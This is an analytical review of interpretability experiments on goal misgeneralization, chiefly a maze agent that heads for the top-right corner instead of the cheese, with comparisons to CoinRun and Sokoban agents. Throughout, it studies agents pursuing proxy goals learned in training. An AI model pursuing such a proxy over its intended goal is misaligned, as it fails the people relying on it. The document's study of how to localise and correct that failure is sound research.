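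Channel 121 can't account for all the wrong moves, even in the mazes selected for its high activity. In the unfamiliar group, the mouse did not take the step towards the cheese in at least 648 of 1,000 mazes. In 604 of those cases it went up, as the channel indicated. In the other 44, the cheese was up and the channel was highly active, but the mouse went another way, so something else in the network caused those errors.

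### What a selection of high sums leaves out

Betley's table shows how often the mouse goes wrong when a channel is highly active. To attribute the failure to the channel, we would need to know how often the channel was highly active when the mouse went wrong, and the two rates can be very different. Suppose that channel 121 had a sum above 30 at one decision square in ten, and that the mouse turned towards the corner in 3,000 of 10,000 unfamiliar mazes. At Betley's rate, the channel would be highly active in 604 of those errors, so it could explain at most about a fifth of them, and other direction channels would have to account for the rest. The real share may be higher or lower.

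The mouse took the step towards the cheese in only about 35 per cent of the mazes Betley selected, whereas Mini and colleagues measured a 71 per cent success rate in unfamiliar decision-square mazes. High activity in channel 121 may mark the mazes where the mouse fails. The difference may also come from maze size, because Betley's mazes were all full-size, while Mini and colleagues included smaller ones, where shorter distances make the cheese easier to reach. To separate the two explanations, we would need the success rate in full-size mazes where channel 121 has low activity.

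We also need a baseline to interpret the 39.1 per cent. Suppose the cheese is the goal that is up in 40 per cent of all unfamiliar decision squares where one of the two goals is up. Then a high sum in channel 121 would give no information about which goal is up. If the baseline were 20 per cent, a high sum would still make the cheese considerably more likely to be the goal that is up, though the link would be weaker than in familiar mazes. Betley's table doesn't include the baseline, so we can say that the channel is much less reliable in unfamiliar mazes, but not whether it still responds more to the cheese than to the corner.

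The two groups also differ in distance, which the comparison doesn't control for. One of Betley's plots shows that channel 121 is less likely to indicate the path to the cheese the further the cheese is from the top-right corner. This gradual decline fits the idea that the channel responds to routes into the top-right area, and so indicates the path to the cheese more often when the cheese is nearby. It fits less well with a mechanism that works inside the training region and fails once the cheese is outside it. A fairer comparison would pair mazes with the cheese just inside and just outside the region, at equal distances from the decision square.

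### Ten candidate channels

Betley repeated the comparison of the eight rotated images for other channels in the layer. Channel 21, for instance, had sums between 22.8 and 34.5 in four of them and no more than 0.8 in the other four, which Betley read as "down or left". The table groups the ten channels with the largest effects by Betley's tentative reading and gives each channel's rank by size of effect:

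| Tentative reading | Channels and their ranks |
|---|---|
| up | 121 (first), 71 (seventh) |
| right | 73 (sixth) |
| down | 123 (ninth), 17 (tenth) |
| left | 80 (third; middling values may mean down), 112 (fifth) |
| up or right | 7 (eighth) |
| up or left | 35 (fourth) |
| down or left | 21 (second) |

Most of these readings are based only on the eight images. Judging by the channel numbers, the layer has at least 124 channels. Some would respond differently to two mazes by chance, so a list of the ten largest effects could include channels with no stable meaning. Betley checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes. Both still fit their readings, and Betley says they "were not cherry-picked". Because channel 73 is only sixth on the list, its result makes it a little more likely that the other readings would hold too.

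The close match between channels 121 and 73 surprised Betley, who checked three times that the code was not computing the same thing twice. A symmetry of the maze could explain the match. Reflecting a maze along the diagonal from the mouse's starting corner to the top-right corner swaps "up" and "right" but leaves both corners in place, so training rewards the two directions equally. This doesn't force a network to learn matching channels, though, and Betley remarks that such similarities are uncommon. The match shows that the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one channel, but both channels come from the same training run, so we don't know whether another run would produce similar ones.

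The same test would be useful for the channels that point down or left. The top-right corner usually lies up or to the right of the mouse, so a signal to go down or left will often lead away from it. If channel 21 still indicated the cheese correctly in unfamiliar mazes, the network would contain both a correct signal and the misleading one in channel 121, and the failure would depend on which had the stronger effect. If channel 21 also became unreliable, the fault would be more general and would probably begin in an earlier layer. Betley did not publish a decision-square table for channel 21.

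### Failures that depend on the layout

The mouse's choice between cheese and corner is far from random, so it is worth looking for the channel that makes it choose wrongly. A regression by Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome from three distances with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" is wrong in 28.6 per cent of mazes and the regression is wrong in 17.6 per cent, so using the three distances removes nearly two-fifths of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be due to chance, since the network outputs probabilities and the researchers sampled only one run per maze.

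Mini and colleagues started with eleven measures of the maze. Ten were distances between five pairs of landmarks, with each pair measured both in a straight line and in steps. The eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the grid. They first tested each measure on its own. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right 5 × 5 region predicted best, with 77.5 per cent accuracy. Six measures beat the 71.4 per cent baseline, and all six involved the cheese and either the corner or the decision square.

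No measure of the distance from the decision square to the corner beat the baseline. This counts against a simple account in which the mouse goes to whichever goal is closer, because the distance to the corner should then matter as much as the distance to the cheese. The position of the cheese seems to matter more than the mouse's position relative to the corner. The distance to the corner may still matter in combination with other measures, even though it predicts nothing alone.

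The six useful measures overlap heavily, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. When two measures rise and fall together, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one without either weight meaning much. Mini and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with all six measures on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only the three whose weights never changed sign. Accuracy with all six was 84.1 per cent, so dropping the other three lowered it only slightly.

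When the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was left out of the three measures, accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent. Leaving out either of the other two instead lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, because each can largely substitute for the other. A pair of example mazes gives more direct evidence that the number of steps matters. The researchers lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distance the same, and the mouse became far less likely to pursue the cheese.

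The distance between cheese and corner predicts the mouse's failures better than the other two measures, and channel 121 also becomes less reliable as this distance grows. Betley noted that the two results agree, which they would if the channel caused the failures, but also if the distance affected an earlier layer that shaped both the channel and the move. Adding the sums of the direction channels to the regression would make the comparison more informative. If the distances then added little to the prediction, any effect they have would probably pass through these channels or something closely correlated with them.

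The behavioural pattern extends beyond the n = 5 network. Mini and colleagues ran the same regression for the networks from n = 3 to n = 15, on about 550 mazes each. In all thirteen, the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when it was further from the corner or more steps from the decision square. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a less consistent effect, which was zero in three networks and had the opposite sign in one. Betley's channel readings cover only one of these networks, so it is unknown whether the others produce the shared pattern through similar channels.

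The choice between goals is not always so predictable. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues studied agents in a simple environment that left some of the goals unspecified. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the choice among them was "often inexplicable", though the researchers still looked for subtle features of the environment that might determine it. The maze agent may be an unusually convenient case because its choice depends on a few easily measured distances.

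### One agent with two proxies

The maze studies concern the mouse's moves, but the network also has a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues examined both outputs in CoinRun, another Procgen game, where the agent runs right past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

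Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had apparently learned to value the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent had never been past it in training, because collecting the coin ended the episode. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate in a typical test run peaked when the agent was just to the left of it. An agent that sought the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. They conclude that the critic's proxy is the wall and the policy's proxy is moving right. They call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because training uses the critic's estimates to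 improve the policy.

This matters for the claim about channels because both outputs receive the same channels from shared convolutional layers and differ only in the layers on top. Since the outputs favour different things, at least part of that difference must come from how the final layers weigh the channels, and studying the channels alone would not reveal it. The maze agent has the same design. Betley's readout shows how its moves follow channel 121, but the critic could respond to that channel quite differently.

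Other evidence about the CoinRun critic is weaker. Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel of an image affects the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The researchers considered only the size of each pixel's effect, because they found it hard to interpret whether the pixel raised or lowered the estimate. They also acknowledge that the maps can't rule out some influence of the coin. The 950 images are better evidence on this point because they allow a direct comparison of scenes with and without the coin.

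An attempt to find the responsible features inside the network had a more basic problem, because no feature it found detected coins regardless of their surroundings. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had studied an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and identified several features, each a direction in activation space. One clearly seemed to detect coins, and the critic seemed to assign them positive value. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the CoinRun and maze experiments, applied the same tools to levels with randomly placed coins. There, the coin generally no longer received positive value, and several features included coins, some together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The post calls these results "somewhat inconclusive".

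Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier study, pointed out in a comment that jbkjr and Langosco had used the unfamiliar levels twice, first to select the most important directions and then to measure how much value the critic assigned to them. A coin direction could still have some influence but too little to be selected, and its absence would then look like a change in the network. Hilton suggested selecting the directions in ordinary levels and measuring them in the unfamiliar ones. He also noted that the unfamiliar levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the one used in training, so the coin's position was not the only change. The images used to interpret a feature are those that activate it most, so coins can appear in most of them even if they contribute little to the activation.

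Betley's comparison largely avoids the selection problem, because channel 121 had already been identified from a pair of mazes before Betley measured it in the two groups. Hilton also asked whether the coin direction becomes less active in unfamiliar levels or whether the critic's later layers respond to it less, and suspected a mixture of both. A similar question applies to the mouse's moves. For channels 121 and 73, readout (how the later layers respond to the channel) hardly changes, while reliability (how well the channel tracks the cheese) changes a great deal. However, the threshold favours the familiar mazes, because Betley set it at 30 on the grounds that a sum above 30 in those mazes almost guaranteed that the cheese was up. Reporting reliability at a range of thresholds would show how much of the 60-point gap depends on that choice.

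## Ablation: what happens when a late channel is switched off

The mouse usually goes up when channel 121 is highly active, but that doesn't show that the channel causes the move. To test this, Betley set all of the channel's activations to zero in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* and let the mouse run through whole mazes with the cheese always exactly in the bottom-right corner. Betley expected switching the channel off to help, because the mouse would rarely need to go up in these mazes but channel 121 would often push it up anyway.

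### A thousand mazes with the cheese at the bottom right

Betley ran the original network and the altered one on 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares. Full-size mazes with the cheese in that corner would have left little to compare, because the success rate in them is extremely low. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of mazes.

| | Original network found the cheese | Original network did not |
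|---|---|---|
| Channel 121 off: found the cheese | 36.6 | 15.7 |
| Channel 121 off: did not | 3.5 | 42.2 |

The original network solved 40.1 per cent of the mazes and the altered one solved 52.3 per cent. The four cells add up to only 98.0 per cent, so about 20 mazes are unaccounted for. Even if only the original network had solved those 20, the altered one would still be ahead by about 10 percentage points.

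The repair and damage shares follow from the cells:

repair share = 15.7 ÷ (15.7 + 42.2) = 15.7 ÷ 57.9 ≈ 27 per cent

damage share = 3.5 ÷ (36.6 + 3.5) = 3.5 ÷ 40.1 ≈ 9 per cent

The repair share could be from 26 to 30 per cent and the damage share from 8 to 13 per cent, depending on which category the missing mazes belong to.

Chance can't explain the overall gain. The two networks had different outcomes in 192 mazes, and the altered one did better in 157 of them. If the channel made no difference, the split should have been close to even.

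Chance could still have inflated both shares. If Betley sampled the moves from the network's probabilities, as Mini and colleagues did, two runs of the same network would end differently in some mazes. In the extreme case, chance would account for all 35 spoiled successes and about 35 of the repairs, and the repair share due to the channel itself would be about 21 per cent.

### What the result establishes

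The ablation left every other filter and weight unchanged, so channel 121 influences where the mouse goes. Betley concludes more specifically that high values in the channel make the mouse go up. The table supports this only indirectly, because it records whether the mouse found the cheese, not which moves it made. Comparing the probability of "up" at each decision square with the channel on and off would be a more direct test.

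Other parts of the network must also produce upward moves. The mouse and the cheese both start in the bottom row, so any route between them has as many steps up as down. A route can avoid upward steps only if the whole bottom row is open. In a 15 by 15 maze, seven squares in that row could each be a wall, and all seven are rarely open. The altered mouse must therefore have gone up at some point in most of the 523 mazes it solved. Channel 71, which Betley also reads as "up", may have contributed to these moves.

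With channel 121 removed, the network still failed in 422 of the 579 mazes where the original had failed. The channel may nonetheless have contributed to those failures, alongside other channels that influence behavior in the same direction.

We also don't know how the mouse failed. The original mouse very rarely gets stuck away from both the cheese and the corner, but the altered mouse might do so more often, since it has lost part of what makes it go up. Some of the 35 runs that changed from success to failure could then reflect a loss of skill, and some of the 422 remaining failures could have changed from ending in the corner to getting stuck elsewhere. Counting where each run ended would settle this.

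### Going up less, or wanting the corner less

A mouse that goes up less will do better in these mazes, even if it is still drawn to the corner. One could leave all the channels alone and lower the probability of "up" in the network's output. If that also raised success by 12 points, the ablation would show that going up is a mistake in these mazes, but little about where in the network the corner preference is located.

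Tests in other mazes would show whether channel 121 pushes the mouse up regardless of what is there or specifically draws it toward the corner. The table shows the results to expect in each case.

| Test with channel 121 off | If the channel pushes up regardless | If it carries the pull of the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top-left corner | success falls | success rises |
| Cheese inside the training region | success falls, unless other channels compensate | little change |
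| Cheese in random places | gains and losses partly cancel | success rises |

Betley did not report any of these tests, but the observations described earlier make the middle column more plausible. When channel 121 was highly active, the cheese was up in 39 per cent of unfamiliar mazes and nearly all familiar ones, so switching the channel off would often remove a push towards the cheese. The damage share of 9 per cent comes from mazes chosen to make "up" a bad move, so it can't be used to estimate the harm in familiar mazes.

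The experiment also lacks a comparison with other channels. Betley reads channels 123 and 17 as "down", so switching them off should lower success when the cheese is at the bottom right. Channels 80 and 112, read as "left", should matter less, since both the cheese and the corner are to the right of the starting square. If switching off these channels, or random ones with similar average activations, also raised success, the gain from switching off channel 121 would probably reflect a general disturbance of the layer. However, Betley picked channel 121 before running this test, so the gain is unlikely to be the result of trying many channels until one happened to work.

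The size of the mazes may have made channel 121 look more important than it is. Ablating a channel changes the most outcomes when the mouse is close to choosing the other branch. In the smaller mazes, the original mouse succeeded 40 per cent of the time, so many of its decisions may have been close. In full-size mazes it nearly always failed, which suggests that it usually favoured the corner by a wide margin. Removing one channel would probably correct a smaller share of those failures, although they are the clearest examples of the behaviour that needs explaining.

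### An ablation with controls

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines another game-playing network, an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Unlike the maze agent, this one has a memory, which consists of 96 channels. The researchers inspected all of them and classed 59 as "path channels", which mark the squares where the agent or a box will later move in a certain direction. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information.

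When the researchers ablated the 59 path channels, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the first group is larger, they also ablated a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3 per cent. The difference between the groups therefore comes mainly from what the channels do, not how many were ablated. The maze experiment has no equivalent of the 10.5 and 41.3 per cent figures.

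Taufeeque and colleagues also avoided replacing activations with zeros. They erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recalculate its activations from the current information, which kept the values closer to those in training. This exact method can't work for the mouse, whose network has no memory to erase.

In a further test, they edited channels according to their labels to change the agent's next move. Across 10,000 moves, editing the channels that represent the paths of boxes and the agent succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time. Editing only the agent's path channels succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. A similar test on the maze agent would show how reliably channel 121 produces "up" and when it has no effect.

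The Sokoban result concerns planning, not a failure under new conditions, but it is relevant to whether behaviour can be localised. The path channels are easy to interpret individually, but they make up more than 60 per cent of the network's memory, so a channel having a simple meaning does not mean that it is one of only a few that matter.

### Switching off sixteen channels

Betley also zeroed 16 channels of the last convolutional layer at once, choosing those that seemed most important in the original pair of mazes. A plot of the mouse's preferred moves on every square showed large changes, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese and not to the top-right corner. Betley concluded only that information is "distributed between lots of different channels", even though some of them have a simple meaning.

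This test can't tell us whether the 16 channels cause the failure, because the mouse was already going to the cheese in that maze. It does suggest that the mouse can pursue the cheese without these channels, at least in one maze. But it doesn't show that the channels had little influence. The 16 probably included channels for several directions, so switching them off may have weakened the pull of both the cheese and the corner without much changing the balance between them.

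Betley considered the test "not very good" for another reason. Some important channels never reach zero, such as channel 7, which ranges from about 20 to 55. Only the variation within that range can carry information about a particular maze. The baseline of about 20 is always present, and training has adjusted the later layers to it. Zeroing the channel removes this baseline as well as the variation. Channel 7 is eighth on the list of largest effects, so it was probably among the 16.

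A natural next step would be to replace activations with something other than zero, though no replacement is best for every network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages. It also mentions "optimal ablation", which replaces a component with whatever constant harms the model's performance least. Optimal ablation would suit channel 7 because it would keep the channel's activation at a typical level while removing the variation.

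However, replacing a channel's activations with their average can do more damage than setting them to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods in convolutional networks that classify small photographs. Zeros did significantly less damage as the number of ablated channels grew, even though each position in the grid had its own average. For the maze network, it is safest to repeat the ablation with several replacements and trust only the effects they all produce.

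### The hypothesis of summed pushes

These results led Betley to the hypothesis of competing pushes, in which the last layers combine the pushes of many components and the mouse takes the branch with the larger total. At a decision square, the choice therefore depends on a margin:

margin = total push towards the cheese − total push towards the corner

The mouse goes to the cheese if the margin is positive. If channel 121 pushes up with strength b and the corner is up, switching the channel off raises the margin by b, which repairs a failure only if the margin was above −b. If the cheese is up, switching the channel off lowers the margin by b, which turns a success into a failure if the margin was below b. The same mechanism produces both the repairs and the damage in the table.

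Part of the hypothesis is true of almost any such network, because a fully connected layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and so adds the channels' contributions together. But these networks usually set negative values to zero between two fully connected layers, so the effect of one channel can depend on the activity of others. The hypothesis is substantive only if this dependence is weak enough for each channel to have a fairly steady effect.

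We can test that, because the network's output reveals the margin. The natural logarithm of the probability of the move towards the cheese, divided by the probability of the move towards the corner, is positive when the cheese is winning and negative when the corner is. If the hypothesis is right:

- Researchers should be able to predict which failures an ablation will repair from the margin in the original run and the activity of the channel.
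- Halving channel 121 should repair some of the failures that switching it off repairs, and few others. Doubling it should create new failures.
- When researchers remove several channels together, the changes in the margin should add up, even though the repair shares do not.

Betley's table fits these predictions but doesn't test them, since it covers one channel at one setting and records only final outcomes. The table could look the same if the channel had a strong effect in some mazes and none in others, depending on what else was active.

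The Sokoban agent resolves conflicts differently. When a box has two possible paths from a square, the channels for the two directions weaken each other there. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths and found that the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two groups of channels, both paths stayed active. In this "winner-takes-all" arrangement, the network selects a path before the signals reach its final layers.

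Something similar could happen in the earlier layers of the maze network, in which case the direction channels would mostly reflect a choice already made. To find out, researchers could look at decision squares where one branch leads up and the other right. If channels 121 and 73 are often both highly active there, the conflict is still unresolved in the last convolutional layer. If one is nearly always inactive, the network has probably resolved the conflict in an earlier layer.

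In 49 of 1,000 unfamiliar mazes, channel 121 was highly active but the mouse did not go up. This is a small hint that the network sometimes makes the choice late, because an active "up" signal reached the final layers in those mazes without determining the move. In the other 951 the mouse did go up, as we would expect whether the network made the choice early or late.

### The comparison with shard theory

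A commenter on the post said that Betley's hypothesis basically describes the network in terms of shard theory. Betley agreed that the theory fits "pretty well" and reported not having it in mind while writing.

Shard theory began as an account of human values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that values are influences on decisions, formed by rewarding events and activated by particular contexts. For example, if seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to meeting the friend gain influence in similar situations later. In a reference entry on the theory, Udell and Noosphere89 also apply the idea to artificial networks. They define shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations" and say that training strengthens those that lead to reward.

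For the mouse, this suggests one learned drive towards cheese and another towards the top-right corner. Training rewarded both, because the cheese was always in the top-right region. In a new maze, the layout determines how active each drive is. This agrees with the finding by Mini and colleagues that the mouse is more likely to pursue cheese that is visually close. That finding isn't independent support for the theory, though, since Turner also proposed and supervised the study.

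Channel 121 is a poor candidate for a shard. A drive towards the corner should favour "up" when the corner is up and "right" when the corner is to the right. Channel 121 is associated with "up" in both cases, and in familiar mazes it nearly always points to the cheese. It looks more like an output that several drives could share. If the network has separate drives for cheese and corner, they are more likely to be in earlier layers or in combinations of channels.

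The comparison also adds little that an experiment could refute, because nearly every network has parts that become active in some contexts and later layers that combine them. Shard theory would make a stronger claim about the mouse if it predicted that researchers could remove one drive and leave the other intact. Removing the corner drive should then send the mouse to the cheese wherever it is, even if the mouse has to go up to reach it, but switching off channel 121 has not had this effect.

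### Few channels or many?

If Betley's hypothesis is right, researchers can trace each push to a component, but not necessarily the failure to a few components, because the failure depends on the total push in each direction. A channel that pushes towards the corner does no harm in a maze where the pushes towards the cheese are stronger, and a failure can result from weak pushes towards the cheese as much as from strong ones towards the corner.

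The hypothesis is still compatible with localisation to a few channels if those channels supplied most of the push towards the corner. Switching off channel 121 alone, one of well over a hundred in the layer, repaired 27 per cent of the failures. If the push was usually much stronger than needed to cause a failure, channel 121 must supply a large part of it. But if the push was usually only just strong enough, switching off even a minor channel could repair a quarter of the failures.

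Researchers could decide between these by switching off more channels, one after another, and measuring the repair share each time. They would need fresh mazes with the cheese in many positions, so that suppressing "up" alone could not succeed. If switching off three or four channels repaired most failures and did little damage, the claim of localisation would be strong. If the repair share rose slowly over dozens of channels, the corner preference would be spread through the layer. If it rose only together with the damage share, the preference would be inseparable in that layer from the ability to navigate.

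## Swapping and editing activations: the channels that track the cheese

A direction channel that points to the corner may only be passing on an error from an earlier layer. Mini and colleagues studied an earlier layer of the same n = 5 network, about halfway through, which contains the eleven cheese-tracking channels. They replaced and edited activations there and recorded how the mouse's moves changed. Their results suggest that the network still represents the cheese when the cheese is far outside the training region, and that the failure arises later or in other channels.

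### What the eleven channels mark

Channel 55 is the best-studied of the eleven. Each activation in its 16 by 16 grid corresponds to a small patch of the 25 by 25 maze. The activations near the cheese are positive and most of the others are negative. The team's first forum post gives typical values of about 0.6 on the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive activations moved with it, including to parts of the maze where the cheese never appeared during training.

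The network's design makes this less surprising. A convolutional filter has the same weights at every position, so a filter that learned to respond to yellow in the top-right corner will also respond to yellow at the bottom left. Training could have weakened the signal outside the top-right region only if that had improved the mouse's reward, and cheese never appeared outside that region during training.

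No single channel seems to be essential. One of the researchers set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, which slightly but reliably weakened the cheese's pull on the mouse and had no other visible effect. We would expect this if ten or more other channels carry much the same information. The channels do differ in their effects, however. Editing channel 88 had a similar effect to editing channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

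### Swapping the channels between mazes

Channels that follow the cheese needn't affect the mouse's moves, and if they do, they may affect them by carrying something else, such as the position of nearby walls. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling, the replacement method that causal scrubbing relies on. For a pair of mazes, A and B, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on maze B and record the activations of the eleven channels.
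2. Run the network on maze A, with the mouse on the decision square.
3. At the halfway layer, overwrite the eleven channels with their values from maze B and leave the other 117 channels as they are.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the most likely action has changed.

If the channels matter only because they mark where the cheese is, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however much the walls differ. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse in maze A should behave as if its cheese had moved.

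Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice at the decision square, largely through the position of the cheese.

The 40 per cent doesn't measure how much the choice depends on these channels, because many swaps would leave the action unchanged even if the channels completely controlled the pursuit of cheese. The new cheese position may lie in the same direction as the old one, or the mouse may head for the corner in either case. Mini and colleagues take the 11 per cent as a sign that the channels also have a weak influence unrelated to the cheese. Some of the 11 per cent could instead come from the abnormal combination of activations that any such swap creates.

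A second version of the test covered every open square in 30 mazes, not just the decision squares. This time the researchers measured the average change in action probabilities, and they repeated the swap with eleven random channels from the rest of the layer.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
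| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese in the other maze made no clear difference for the random channels, but it did for the cheese-tracking channels, which supports the hypothesis. But the difference is small. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place had 70 per cent as much effect as using a maze with the cheese in a random place, so on this measure most of the channels' influence seems unrelated to the cheese. The averages also come from only 30 mazes and have no margins of error.

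Mini and colleagues call these results "somewhat weaker than expected" if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect that they picked channels with an unusually large effect on the mouse's moves in general, which would raise both figures in the first row. A comparison in their forum post supports this suspicion. Swapping channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18 per cent with the same cheese position and 0.31 per cent with a different one, while swapping channel 52, chosen at random, changed them by 0.06 per cent in both cases.

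They also note that the average ignores how the changes are distributed. In a corridor there is usually only one sensible move, so the position of the cheese matters mainly at a few junctions. A complete reversal at one decision square barely changes an average over a hundred squares. A commenter on the forum post suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse visits it, which would reduce this problem. The decision-square test is more relevant than the average to why the mouse chooses the corner, though it lacks the control with random channels.

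The outcome also depended on where the cheese was in the other maze. When the researchers copied the channels from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that spot, but when the cheese was at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Copying only the cheese channels thus reproduced the original failure. This could mean that the later layers don't respond to a cheese signal at the bottom right, or that the signal was already weak in the maze it was copied from. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to control the strength of the signal themselves.

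### Moving the target by hand

Mini and colleagues wrote a false cheese position into the network. They chose a square in the maze, found the matching position in channel 55, and set that single activation to +5.5. The mouse often walked to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. At other times it ignored the chosen square, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

To measure the effect, they defined the *normalized path probability* of a square. Take the shortest path from the mouse's starting square to the target, and let p₁ to pₜ be the probabilities that the network gives to the right action at each of its t steps. The measure is their geometric mean:

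normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The root makes long and short paths comparable. If the network gives each correct step a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.9 whatever the length of the path. A single unlikely step lowers the result a lot. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.52, while the ordinary average would be 0.7.

On a ten-step path, a value of 0.65 corresponds to a chance of about 1.3 per cent that the mouse walks the whole path without deviating. A mouse that hesitates or turns back may still arrive, so the true chance of reaching the target is higher, but this measure doesn't give it.

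The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes for these measurements, which left the corner as the main competitor. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels.

This comparison also eases the worry that the edit works through a hidden pathway, which arises because +5.5 is about nine times channel 55's normal activation on the cheese. The edit of all eleven channels used much smaller values and worked slightly better, so the effect doesn't depend on one extreme activation. In another variant, the team set channel 55 to −0.2 everywhere except at the target. The mouse responded in nearly the same way, which suggests that the effect depends mainly on the peak rather than on the pattern in the rest of the channel.

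Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has further cheese-seeking circuits outside the eleven channels. This is plausible, given that they found the eleven by eye, but the comparison doesn't quite establish it. Real cheese produces a pattern of activations around its position, with a different strength in each channel, while the edit puts the same single number in every channel. Part of the gap could arise because the edit is crude. A fairer test would copy the complete activations of the eleven channels from the same maze with cheese on the target. If real cheese still worked better, other channels would have to be responsible for the rest of the gap.

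Whichever method the researchers used, retargeting worked best for squares near the path from the starting square to the top-right corner and grew weaker with distance from that path. In a version that edited the seven most effective channels, the path probability fell from about 0.9 for squares on the path to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. Part of this decline is unrelated to the edit, because the unmodified mouse is also less likely to go to distant squares. Mini and colleagues therefore divided the probability with the edit by the probability without it. The ratio stayed above 1, so the edit helped at every distance, though less for squares far from the path.

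### Vectors that work in one direction only

The edits to channel 55 required researchers to know which channel to change. A steering vector doesn't, because it covers the whole layer. To make a *cheese vector* for a maze, Mini and colleagues ran the network twice with the mouse on its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then added a multiple α of this vector at every step of the mouse's run:

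new activations = normal activations + α × (activations with cheese − activations without cheese)

On the starting square, α = −1 restores the activations of the maze without cheese, so the result is trivial there. It is not trivial on other squares, because the vector stays the same when the mouse moves.

Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese in most of 100 mazes. At the decision square, the median probability of moving towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03, according to the team's forum post, and the probability of moving towards the corner rose. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the vector did more than disturb the layer. Adding the vector, however, had almost no effect.

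The team first thought the vector might capture a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. The vector also worked in a different maze, but only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, which a general motivation would not explain. They later interpreted subtracting the vector as hiding the cheese at one location. In many mazes the mouse then behaved just as it did with no cheese present, but in a few it didn't, so this interpretation is only approximately right.

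The researchers computed a second vector, for the top-right corner, by altering a maze so that its corridors reached further into that corner and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this *top-right vector* made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right.

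Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner, which the top-right vector raises. That would explain why adding the vector works but not why subtracting it fails. A simpler explanation for both vectors is that an edit works when it produces roughly the activations of a real maze. Subtracting the cheese vector does this for a maze without cheese, and adding the top-right vector does it for a maze with a more open corner. The reverse operations match no real maze, since adding the cheese vector adds cheese where there already is some, and subtracting the top-right vector removes an opening that isn't there. On this account, the vectors change the network's representation of the maze, and neither isolates a preference. The account is incomplete, because the +5.5 edit to channel 55 also matches no real maze but works.

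These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to repair the mouse's goal. The two operations that work, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, produce more of the failure, because they make the mouse ignore the cheese or strengthen its attraction to the corner. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector might have corrected the goal, but neither does anything useful. Mini and colleagues achieve some of the "controlling" in their title, but they don't report what share of failures any intervention repairs.

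### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to reach it

The team's forum post described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter objected that the channel more likely encodes a belief about where the cheese is, because moving the cheese should change the agent's model of the world but not its motivation.

The team replied that one way to redirect the agent's motivation is to change its representation of where the cheese is. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target, which tracks the cheese if there is any. Any motivation must consist of operations that don't look like motivation individually, so channel 55 can be part of one even if it seems only to record a position. Another reply gave a more specific reason. Channels such as 42 and 88 all mark the cheese, but each seems to trigger a different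 part of cheese-seeking, which encourages pursuit under slightly different conditions.

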